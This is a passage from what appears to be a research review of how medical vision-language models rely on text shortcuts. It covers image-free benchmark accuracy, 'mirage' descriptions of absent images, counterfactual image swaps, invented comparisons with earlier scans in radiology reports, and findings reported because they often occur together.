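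An experiment in Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), *Mirage*, makes memorisation a less likely explanation, at least for one benchmark. The researchers trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no image input, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its training data is unlikely to have contained the test questions.

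The radiologists presumably had no such practice with the question set, so the comparison is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better. It does show that the questions and options in ReXVQA share regularities strong enough to produce a top score on test questions from the same source.

### Accuracy without the image

Gu and colleagues also removed the images from two larger sets of cases, most of which include a short description of the patient's history and symptoms. On 743 NEJM cases, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 67.6% and GPT-4o's from 66.9% to 37.3%. On 1,141 *JAMA* cases, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 86.6% to 82.9% and GPT-4o's from 69.9% to 68.9%.

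A high score without the image isn't necessarily a fault, since a doctor can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history. The clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged most of the JAMA cases solvable from the text. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, a 2026 study by Buckley and colleagues in *Nature Communications* found that multimodal models answered clinical image challenges more accurately when the case text was more informative. The 175 selected NEJM questions are better evidence of shortcuts because clinicians had checked that the text did not contain the answer.

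GPT-4o scored 3.4% on those 175 questions without the image, far below chance, because it mostly refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the image is missing, but accuracy scoring counts it as an error and gives full credit for a lucky guess.

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. They defined the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images. Averaged over benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, and the medical benchmarks were more vulnerable to this than the general ones.

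Those percentages sound worse than they are because the mirage score doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. The VQA-RAD test set in the study consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%. The researchers also stress that accuracy without images was always larger than the accuracy images added. This is nearly automatic on yes/no questions, since random guessing gets 50% right and images can add at most another 50 percentage points.

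The counts in the paper allow a rough correction for guessing on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions with five options. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (43.8%) and scored 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing leaves 23.8 points without images and 41.5 with them, which lowers the ratio to 57%. The same correction lowers Gemini-3-Pro's score from 47% to 25%. The text therefore accounts for a good deal of the performance, but the share depends heavily on the model.

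To remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions remained, and on these GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%. Some of the drop is due to the selection itself, which removes questions a model guessed correctly by luck as well as those with real text cues, and keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. If one of these models ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero. GPT-5.1's score, which is below the 20% expected from guessing, is therefore consistent with the text still leading it to wrong answers when the image was present.

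### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model may describe an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models gave confident descriptions of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave such confident descriptions in 90–100% of cases. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the usual format with clear lungs, no effusion and no pneumothorax. Asked about an MRI scan, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large acute stroke on the left side of the brain.

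The researchers call this the mirage effect and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. A description of a missing image also fits the broader definition of hallucination, since no image supports it. The measured rates may be somewhat high because GPT-5, which judged the replies, counted as a mirage any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. That would include a confident general answer that described nothing. The models produced mirages less often in their chat interfaces than through the API, at least until the prompt mentioned an attachment.

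In a separate test, researchers gave Gemini-3-Pro prompts that said one image was attached, when none was, and asked for a final diagnosis. They repeated the prompt 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Overall, the model's answers named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. Asking for a diagnosis may suggest that something is wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model leans towards disease in general. In a clinic, though, someone could easily send this kind of prompt when an image has failed to upload.

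Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess may underestimate its language prior. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most question categories under this instruction than when they omitted the image without comment. They suggest that a model which proceeds as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. This explanation is speculative because the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the results. But if the difference is real, a benchmark designer who screens questions by asking models to guess will leave in many that the models can answer from text.

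### Comparing real, blank and shuffled images

Tests without images can reveal what the text alone supports, but they don't show whether the model uses an image when it has one. For that, researchers use counterfactual images, which are inputs altered in a controlled way to see whether the output changes. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked each question three times: with the real image, with a uniform grey image, and with a shuffled image, meaning one drawn at random from the same benchmark. They defined four measures in March 2026:

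- **Visual Reliance Score (VRS)** = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the shuffled image.
- **Blank Drop** = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the blank image.
- **Image Sensitivity** = P(answer to real image ≠ answer to shuffled image), whether or not either answer is right.
- **Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR)** = P(the reasoning makes a visual claim, and the answer is the same for the real and shuffled images).

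For the HVRR, a program searches the model's reasoning for visual wording such as "shows", "left" or "irregular", ignoring phrases that repeat the question. The paper's appendix gives a different calculation, dividing by the number of responses with visual claims, but the published percentages match the definition above.

Training MedVLThinker, a set of medical reasoning models, on 23,000 text-only medical questions improved the models' scores on image benchmarks by about 1.38%, while training on PMC-VQA's images and questions added only 0.16%. The developers thought the text-only data might simply be better. Zafar and colleagues, who wanted to explain this odd result, suspected that the benchmarks rewarded knowledge of text.

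They compared three publicly released versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. One had no medical training. The MedVLThinker developers had trained the other two by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer against the key, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. One of these models was trained on the text-only questions and the other on PMC-VQA. The results below are for 100 four-option questions from PMC-VQA.

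| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | VRS | Blank Drop | Image Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 29% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 63% |
| Text-only training | 44% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Image–text training | 57% | 48% | 44% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 55% |

With the wrong image, the base model's accuracy fell from 50% to 25%, no better than guessing. The accuracy of the model trained on images and text fell only from 57% to 44%. This model beat the base model by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with a blank or wrong one. An ordinary results table would show only the 7-point gain, and a reader would probably attribute it to better image reading.

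The sample is small. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the 7-point gain is about one standard error and could easily be noise, while the 19-point gains are close to three standard errors each. So the evidence that the model can do more without the right image is much stronger than the evidence for the accuracy improvement that the training was meant to produce.

### Why rewarding correct answers can strengthen the language prior

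The next-token loss at least encourages a model to match the frequencies in its data. A reward for correct answers encourages it to go further. Take a set of yes/no questions in which 80% of the answers are "yes", and let *p* be the probability that a model says "yes" without using the image. Its expected reward is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The expected reward keeps rising until p = 1, whereas the next-token loss is lowest at p = 0.8. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for raising an 80% probability to nearly 100%.

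A stronger prior reduces the image's influence on the answer. If the prior probability of "yes" is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the model will switch to "no" only if the image is more than four times as likely in a patient without the finding as in one with it. At 99%, the image has to be more than 99 times as likely. A scan that would have changed the model's answer before training may no longer do so, even if the encoder extracts the same information from it.

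A model that reads every scan perfectly earns a reward of 1.0 on these questions, against 0.8 for one that always answers "yes", so learning from the images can still raise the reward. But a model that nearly always answers "yes" seldom tries "no", so training has few chances to reward an answer that follows the image.

This reward does not depend on the reasoning being correct either. If a model writes "the scan shows a mass in the left lobe" and then picks the right option, training makes the whole output more likely even if there is no mass, so it can directly reinforce a fabrication. Researchers have responded with contrastive training, as in the July 2026 study CORAL, and with decoding methods that subtract the language prior.

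The PMC-VQA results fit this account, but the results on the other benchmarks fit it less well. If training had made the model rely more on text in general, its accuracy with blank images should have risen on those benchmarks too. Instead, it stayed at 48% on PathVQA and 44% on VQA-RAD, and fell from 53% to 45% on SLAKE. The model appears to have learned text patterns specific to PMC-VQA, the dataset it trained on. Zafar and colleagues didn't compare it with a version trained on the same data with a different reward, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the dataset. Ordinary training on PMC-VQA might have taught the model the same patterns.

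### What an unchanged answer means

Average Image Sensitivity across the four benchmarks fell from 48.2% for the base model to 39.8% after image–text training. Image Sensitivity fell on every benchmark, most sharply on VQA-RAD, from 43% to 29%. The benchmarks total 400 questions, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single benchmark. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the remaining 60.2% of answers after image–text training ignore the image entirely.

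That conclusion goes too far, because the same answer can be right for both images. A perfect reader of X-rays might answer yes/no questions about a finding that 80% of the patients have. Two patients picked at random would differ only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the reader's Image Sensitivity would be 32%. The image–text model also scored 32% on PathVQA. But every time the perfect reader changed an answer, the new one would be wrong for the original patient, which would give a VRS of 0.32. The model's VRS was 0.04, because when the image changed, its wrong answers became right nearly as often as its right answers became wrong.

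The fall in Image Sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8% after image–text training overstates the loss of useful dependence on the image. Zafar and colleagues report that, on average, the real image gave a right answer and the shuffled one a wrong answer in 26.8% of cases before this training and 23.2% after. The reverse happened in 14% of cases before and 13.3% after. These two declines account for roughly half of the drop in Image Sensitivity. The other half must be mostly a decline in switches from one wrong answer to another, and a model that makes fewer of these arbitrary switches has lost little of value.

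On PathVQA, the model with text-only training scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones, a VRS of −0.09. The paper describes this as performing better with mismatched images, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.21 to 0.05) includes zero, so the sample doesn't show that the wrong images helped. The intervals for the other two models also include zero. With 100 questions, these intervals are too wide to show whether the images matter.

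The HVRR was 38% for the base model, 40% after text-only training and 43% after image–text training. About four in ten responses therefore contained a visual claim and led to an answer that stayed the same when the image was replaced with another. Zafar and colleagues call these claims ungrounded, but the test compares only the answers and does not check the claims. A model might correctly describe a clear left lung in one X-ray and an enlarged heart in another, and answer "no" to a question about fractures both times. The first description would still be counted as hallucinated in the HVRR. The researchers also describe a manual audit of 50 responses per model, which could have shown how many claims were false, but they do not report its results.

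Visual language in the reasoning is almost no indication of whether the answer depended on the image. After image–text training, 60.2% of all answers were the same for both images, compared with 60.9% among responses with a visual claim. For the base model, the figures were 51.8% and 54.5%.

One pair of responses includes a plainly false visual claim. Both models were asked whether the liver was normal, but the researchers had replaced the original abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The image–text model replied that this type of image can't settle the question. The text-only-trained model also noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but it still described the liver's size and shape as normal and kept its answer.

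### Swapping X-rays by their labels

Random shuffling leaves it unclear whether an answer should change. Lotfinia and colleagues solved this by choosing the replacement image according to its label. They asked 2,548 yes/no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray once with one from another patient who had the same label for that finding, and once with one from a patient who had the opposite label. A model that reads the X-ray correctly should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

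For the questions that each system had answered correctly with the original X-ray, they subtracted the share of answers that changed under the same-label swap from the share that changed under the opposite-label swap. A perfect reader would score 100. A system that always gives the same answer scores 0, so a language prior alone can't raise the score. For the questions that require the image, the table also gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose answer is "no". A constant answer scores 50% on this measure, the same as random guessing.

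| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 66.0% |

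(The differences for Gemma-4-26B don't match exact subtraction because the researchers used only cases with an answer under both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so it would fabricate every absent finding it was asked about. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but hardly more often when the label changed than when it stayed the same. The difference was 1.4, with an interval that includes zero. Zafar and colleagues' measure would have counted these changes as Image Sensitivity. Mistral usually answered "no", so most of its errors were omissions.

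The other three multimodal models clearly used the X-rays, but when the new patient had the opposite label, they still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were wrong for that patient. The labels come from reports and contain errors, so even an excellent reader would score below 100. The image-only classifier, a simple statistical model for each finding on top of a frozen image encoder, beat every multimodal system on both measures.

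MedGemma-27B-text, which takes no images, scored 55.3% over all 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral and 13.5 points behind Gemma-4-26B. In an earlier version of the paper, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested nine systems, and a text-only model scored within 5.7 points of the best multimodal one. On questions that required the image and that both models answered, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher. In the swap test on 1,380 questions about CheXpert images, every system showed the same type of behaviour as before.

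The study also gives a reason to be careful with blank images. When the researchers replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. With no image at all, Gemma refused every such question, while Qwen said "yes" to 30.5% and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. The same model can appear to have different language priors depending on how the experimenter removes the image. A large Blank Drop may mean that a model needs the X-ray, or only that it says "no" when shown a grey rectangle.

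For 452 questions, radiologists had marked the part of the X-ray that showed the finding. Blacking out that region changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blacking out a region of the same size in a far corner changed only 3% to 10%, so the models depended on the marked evidence to some extent. Covering a comparable place in the chest, often the mirror image of the marked region, changed more answers than covering the corner but fewer than covering the marked region.

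An answer that stays the same after masking does not necessarily come from the text. The image-only classifier, which has no text, changed 6.3% of its correct answers, the lowest rate among the systems that used the image. It may have used signs of disease outside the marked region, or some of the image shortcuts that other classifiers use. The mask also covered only one region at a time, so some of the evidence stayed visible in cases with several marked regions.

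Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems were no more confident in answers that depended on the marked region than in other answers, so their confidence didn't help to distinguish the two.

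## Comparisons with earlier scans that the model never saw

In report generation, the model usually has no question or answer options to guess from, but it can still pick up the habits of the radiologists who wrote its training reports, such as comparing a scan with earlier ones. A radiologist who has compared today's X-ray with last week's may write that an effusion is "unchanged". Developers have often paired that sentence with today's image alone, so the model learns to write "unchanged" about patients whose earlier scans it never received.

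*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls such statements temporal hallucinations. Its example comes from the report of a man whose doctors had drained fluid from his chest: "Moderate right pneumothorax, new from prior exam." The current image alone can't show that the pneumothorax is new.

### Why the model guesses

Suppose 65% of patients have an earlier scan, and radiologists write a comparison in 90% of those patients' reports and use similar wording in 10% of the rest. A model that can't tell the two groups apart minimises its loss by assigning every report a 62% probability of containing a comparison (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1). If it received the earlier scans, it could learn the separate rates of 90% and 10%. The current image may hint that an earlier scan exists, since a patient with several tubes has probably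 had other X-rays, but it doesn't show whether an effusion has grown.

Reports in MIMIC-CXR often refer to earlier scans. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found at least one of 18 keywords, such as "unchanged", "stable" or "prior", in 76.3% of the reports. This figure somewhat overstates the number of comparisons, because "change" also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes", which describe the current image.

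Comparisons can also hide findings. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024) notes that follow-up reports are often shorter and cover only what has changed. A model trained on them could learn to omit an abnormality that the original radiologist had already described elsewhere.

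### Counting the references

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a report generator called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR. Using a regular expression (a text-matching pattern), they found references to unavailable earlier studies in 43.0% of the generated reports. They started with this error because experts often disagree about whether a disease is present, which makes invented diseases harder to count.

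Invented comparisons with earlier scans are the clearest known case of dataset bias causing hallucination in these models. When a model reports a disease that isn't there, the cause could be a weak encoder, a wrong label or a misleading mark on the image. When it invents a comparison, we know the missing input is the earlier scan, which even a perfect encoder couldn't recover from the current X-ray. A program can also count these errors by their wording, without anyone having to assess the disease.

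Some invented comparisons will turn out to be true. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) found an earlier study for 88.6% of its MIMIC-CXR test samples, and many effusions are unchanged. A true comparison is still a hallucination if nothing in the model's input supports it.

Word searches also miscount references to earlier scans. Banerjee and colleagues searched for 43 word fragments, including "lower", which would match "right lower lobe" in a report with no comparison. Their program and the expert reviewers agreed on the number of lines referring to earlier scans in 135 of 165 generated reports. On average, the program counted 0.76 such lines per report and the reviewers counted 0.63.

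### Removing comparisons from the training reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of removing comparisons with earlier scans from MIMIC-CXR reports. In the first, a classifier flagged sentences that contained comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a small language model labelled each word "keep" or "remove". They developed both methods on 103 hand-edited reports and chose word removal because it was cheaper and matched the hand edits better. Its F1 score, which balances missed and wrongful deletions, was 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the GPT-3 method.

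Across the dataset, word removal cut keyword instances from 259,376 to 82,074. It also left broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Deleting words also can't recover lost information. If the radiologist wrote "heart size is stable", someone has to look at the image to know whether to replace "stable" with "normal" or "enlarged".

Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a system that builds reports by retrieving existing reports or sentences that match the image. Its scores rose slightly on every measure, including from 0.1083 to 0.1112 on RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings in two reports. However, the researchers had also removed comparisons from the test reports, which favours a system that makes fewer of them. They didn't report how often the retrained system still referred to earlier scans.

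Quigley and colleagues retrained RadTex after deleting whole sentences from the training reports, using the same search that they had used to count hallucinated references to earlier scans. These references fell by 99.8%, and the CheXpert F1, which measures agreement on disease labels, fell by 4.0%. A deleted sentence can contain a real finding as well as a comparison, which may explain the lower F1. In a separate test of how well the encoder's features predicted nine diseases, deleting the sentences raised the AUC slightly, from 0.787 to 0.793.

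The 99.8% is almost certainly too optimistic. The paper describes the deleted sentences as those containing "prior" or "compar", but sample reports from the cleaned model still describe oedema (fluid in the lungs) that "has worsened" and devices that are "unchanged in position". A search for those two strings would miss both phrases, so the original 43.0% is probably an undercount. Still, removing a phrase from the training text almost eliminated it from the output, which is strong evidence that the training text was the cause.

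### Preference training against comparisons

Banerjee and colleagues started with a model they had already trained on MIMIC-CXR. They selected about 20,000 training reports containing the string "compar" and had GPT-4 remove the comparisons line by line. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines such as "No change from prior image". This gave 19,806 pairs, each with an edited report as the preferred output and the original as the one to avoid.

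They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

L = − log σ(β [log (π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

Here x is the image and prompt, y₊ the edited report, y₋ the original, π the model being trained and π₀ the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the edited report becomes more probable relative to the original.

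Most lines in a pair are the same in both reports and contain nothing wrong, so the researchers also tried giving these lines half weight or no weight. The table compares the results with the starting model and with ordinary next-token training on the edited reports. The counts of references to earlier scans come from 1,383 test studies, and the error rates come from expert reviews of 33 studies.

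| Further training | Lines with a reference, per report | Reports with a reference | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

The half-weight version removed the most references but had the highest error rate. The rise from 64% to 85% amounts to only seven of the 33 reports, but RadGraph F1 on the original test reports also fell significantly, from 0.2005 to 0.1746. With equal weights, DPO removed more than two-thirds of the lines with references, and the experts found no increase in major errors, although 33 studies are too few to rule out a moderate increase.

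Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the second row that better data alone can't remove these hallucinations, but a simpler explanation fits their counts. GPT-4 missed many comparisons when it edited the training reports, which still contained 23,169 lines with references, or about 1.17 per report. The model trained on them produced 1.28 per report, so it seems to have learned the rate in its training data, as expected from next-token training. The much larger drop in RadTex, after a stricter deletion, also suggests that ordinary training can work if the data is clean enough. DPO's advantage is that it worked with imperfect edits, because it learns from the difference between two reports.

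### Steering the model's internal representations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a model trained on data cleaned of comparisons loses the ability to make valid ones when a doctor does supply an earlier scan. Neither the reference counts nor the accuracy scores capture this drawback. The paper's method leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it writes, so a user could switch the correction off.

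They gave the model pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without, and subtracted the resulting hidden states. A language model sorted the findings into classes such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". The researchers extracted the main direction of difference for each class, made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. They hoped that the average, v, would keep the style of comparison while the medical content cancelled out. At each step of writing, they changed a hidden state h to

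h′ = ‖h‖ · norm(h / ‖h‖ + λv)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, norm rescales a vector to length 1, and λ is a negative number that pushes the state away from comparisons without changing its length.

A detector scored the output of BiomedGPT, a medical multimodal model, for comparisons with earlier scans. On MIMIC-CXR, the best setting lowered the average score from 0.2373 to 0.1889 and the number of flagged sentences per report from 0.22 to 0.16. The share of words in comparative phrases fell only from 0.81% to 0.79%, so the reduction is modest at best.

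The F1 for disease labels rose from 0.2242 to 0.3208, which the paper presents as evidence that removing comparisons also improves accuracy. But another version of the method raised F1 to 0.2950 without changing the detector score or the share of comparative words. Most of the gain may therefore not come from removing comparisons.

The sample reports also show that steering can remove a real finding along with an invented comparison, a loss that is not visible in the average F1. For one patient, the radiologist had listed pulmonary oedema. The original model mentioned the oedema but invented its "interval progression", and the steered model left out the oedema entirely.

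Steering with v worsened the detector score on a second, smaller model and had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute the LLaVA-Med result to the way it combines images and text. However, LLaVA-Med's reports contained no comparative phrases before steering, so there was little for the method to remove.

### Supplying the earlier scan

All of these methods teach the model to avoid comparisons. Giving it the earlier scan makes comparisons legitimate and also lets it learn when not to make them. Bannur and colleagues built MAIRA-2, Microsoft's chest X-ray model, to accept the earlier frontal image and its report. About 64% of its MIMIC-CXR training samples included them, so the model trained on examples both with and without them.

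Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three medical models with up to two earlier studies per patient, along with additional views and the reason for the scan. They report that temporal hallucinations fell by 12.2% in the findings section and 18.0% in the impression, the radiologist's summary. DPO produced much larger reductions, though the studies used different models and counts. Agreement with the reference reports improved by 1.3 to 7.1 points, whereas RadTex lost accuracy when its developers deleted comparisons. Kang's baseline models received only a single current image, so the results don't isolate the effect of the earlier scans.

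Later systems use the same approach. The prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the earlier X-ray and findings only when a previous study exists.

A model can still make errors when it has the earlier scan. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by that model's developers, describes a patient whose lung disease had worsened between two X-rays. Harrison.Rad and GPT-5.4 described the change correctly, but Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large effusion and fabricated two catheters. One case chosen by a developer is a poor basis for ranking models, but it shows that a word search can no longer identify the errors once the earlier scan is available, because someone has to check both images. Providing an earlier report may also create a new shortcut, since many findings persist and a model could copy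 the earlier text instead of examining the new image.

### Stock sentences about normal anatomy

A second reporting habit is the use of stock phrases about normal anatomy, such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". In the CT reports used by Bumgardner and colleagues, text describing normal findings dominated the training signal. Such phrases can also raise a model's test scores. In *MAIRA-1* (2023), on the predecessor of MAIRA-2, the highest-scoring outputs were largely for cases without findings, where reports follow a standard format.

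A baseline in the RadTex study shows how much familiar wording can contribute to a model's score. Quigley and colleagues paired each test X-ray with a randomly chosen report from the training data. These reports scored 0.089 on BLEU-2, which measures overlap in words and word pairs. RadTex scored 0.100 when it generated reports without prompts. When it was prompted with diseases identified by a classifier, it scored only 0.069, although its F1 for disease labels was 0.349, compared with 0.177 for the random reports. The prompted reports probably scored lower on BLEU-2 because they covered only suspected abnormalities and left out the usual sentences about normal findings.

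These scores don't measure how often a stock sentence is false. Unlike an invented comparison, "no pneumothorax" can be supported by the current image, so counting the errors requires judging whether the disease is present. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* includes a test limited to abnormal findings, so models earn no credit for normal sentences. Such a test would count a false "no pneumothorax" only as a missed pneumothorax.

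## Findings reported because they often occur together

Reports use the stock sentence "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" to rule out two diseases, and they also tend to report the two as present together. When two findings often appear together in the training reports, a model that has detected one can lower its loss by predicting the other, even if the image doesn't show it. If a patient has only one of them, the model can then fabricate the other.

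### Effusion and pneumothorax in MIMIC-CXR

In *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation via Causal Inspired Counterfactual Augmentation*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted how often MIMIC-CXR reports mention the two diseases together. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Pneumothorax positive | Pneumothorax negative |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 7,667 | 195,425 |
| Effusion positive | 3,552 (46.3%) | 30,988 (15.9%) |
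| Effusion negative | 1,345 (17.5%) | 153,822 (78.7%) |
| Effusion neither positive nor negative | 2,770 (36.1%) | 10,615 (5.4%) |

Effusion is 2.9 times as common in reports with a pneumothorax as in reports without one. The ratio depends on how we treat the last row, where the report is uncertain about effusion or doesn't mention it. If we leave those reports out, the rates become 72.5% and 16.8%, and the ratio rises to 4.3. The true rate of effusion among the patients with a pneumothorax could be from 46.3% to 82.5%, depending on how many of the 2,770 in that row had an effusion.

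A model that always added an effusion after reporting a pneumothorax would contradict at least 1,345 reports. Ruling out effusion whenever there is no pneumothorax would cause more errors, because the model would omit 30,988 effusions, about 90% of those in the table.

The association also differs greatly by direction. Pneumothorax appears in only 10% of reports with an effusion, although that is about 12 times its rate in reports that rule out an effusion. Song and colleagues swap the two diseases in their discussion and conclude that a patient with an effusion is more likely than not to have a pneumothorax. Their table comes closer to showing that a patient with a pneumothorax is more likely than not to have an effusion.

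They also call the association spurious because neither disease causes the other. But one finding can still be evidence of another if both share a cause, such as a chest injury, or if treating one can cause the other. The patient in Kang and colleagues' example had a new pneumothorax after doctors drained fluid from his chest.

A radiologist can therefore reasonably use the association, as long as the image can still change the conclusion. Suppose the lower chest looks clean, and this counts against an effusion as strongly as the clean scan did in the earlier example (20 to 1). The probability of effusion then falls from 46.3% to about 4%, or from 15.9% to about 1%. The pneumothorax is a good reason to look again, but the answer depends largely on the image. The association becomes a shortcut when the model's estimate stays near 46% however the lower chest looks, because the model is then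 using the pneumothorax in place of evidence for the effusion.

### Shared image features

One finding can raise the probability of another through the image encoder. An X-ray projects the whole chest onto a flat picture, so the signs of different diseases overlap. A feature that responds to haziness at the base of the lung may help predict effusion, pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue, and training on any of these labels will strengthen it. A feature may also reflect how ill the patient is overall. For example, patients too sick to stand are X-rayed lying down, and a model that recognises this view can raise its scores for many diseases at once.

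In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested for such links by adding one disease at a time to X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. Their editing tool combines RoentGen, an existing image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, with an image-editing method. They made six edited versions of each X-ray and ran four published models on them. In all four, adding a single disease changed the predictions for all the others. Even Ark+, the least affected model, raised its scores for every finding when the researchers added a lung mass.

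The result is hard to interpret because RoentGen, the editing tool, often added more than the researchers had requested. When they requested a disease other than an enlarged heart, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the edited images, and in 92% when they requested oedema. A classifier that raised its score for an enlarged heart was therefore often right. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so it may have learned the same disease pairs that the experiment was meant to separate.

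A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. They saw no real X-rays, so we don't know how many of those they would have called realistic. Cooke and colleagues also used three neural networks to measure whether each edited image or a real follow-up X-ray of the same patient was closer to the original. The edited images were closer by one network's measure, while the real follow-ups were generally closer by the other two. The researchers acknowledge that even a convincing edit can contain traces that people miss but a model can detect.

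They then trained a classifier on real and edited X-rays together. Its AUC rose by 3–19% on images from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR, and by 1–11% for five of six diseases on datasets from elsewhere. Adding one disease to an image now had much less effect on the scores for the others. But each edited image was supposed to show only one disease, and the classifier learned this pattern too, so it tended to score other diseases too low when one was present. In a report generator, the same reversed shortcut would cause reports to omit findings in patients with several diseases, who are often the sickest.

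### Words already written

The second source of these errors is the text itself, because a model writing from left to right bases each word partly on the earlier ones. During training, a radiologist wrote those earlier words and they are usually right, so the model learns to rely on them. When the model generates a report, it relies on words it wrote itself, which may be wrong.

Writing a finding down also removes the uncertainty about it. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a pneumothorax. Based on the MIMIC-CXR rates alone, the probability of an effusion should be 34% (0.6 × 46.3% + 0.4 × 15.9%). If the model then writes "there is a pneumothorax" and treats this as certain, the probability of an effusion rises to 46%, although the image has not changed.

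Most evidence on this route comes from everyday photographs. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines hallucination snowballing, in which an earlier false statement misleads the later output. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly invented objects were associated with the other objects in a caption. For objects a and b, they used

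|S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

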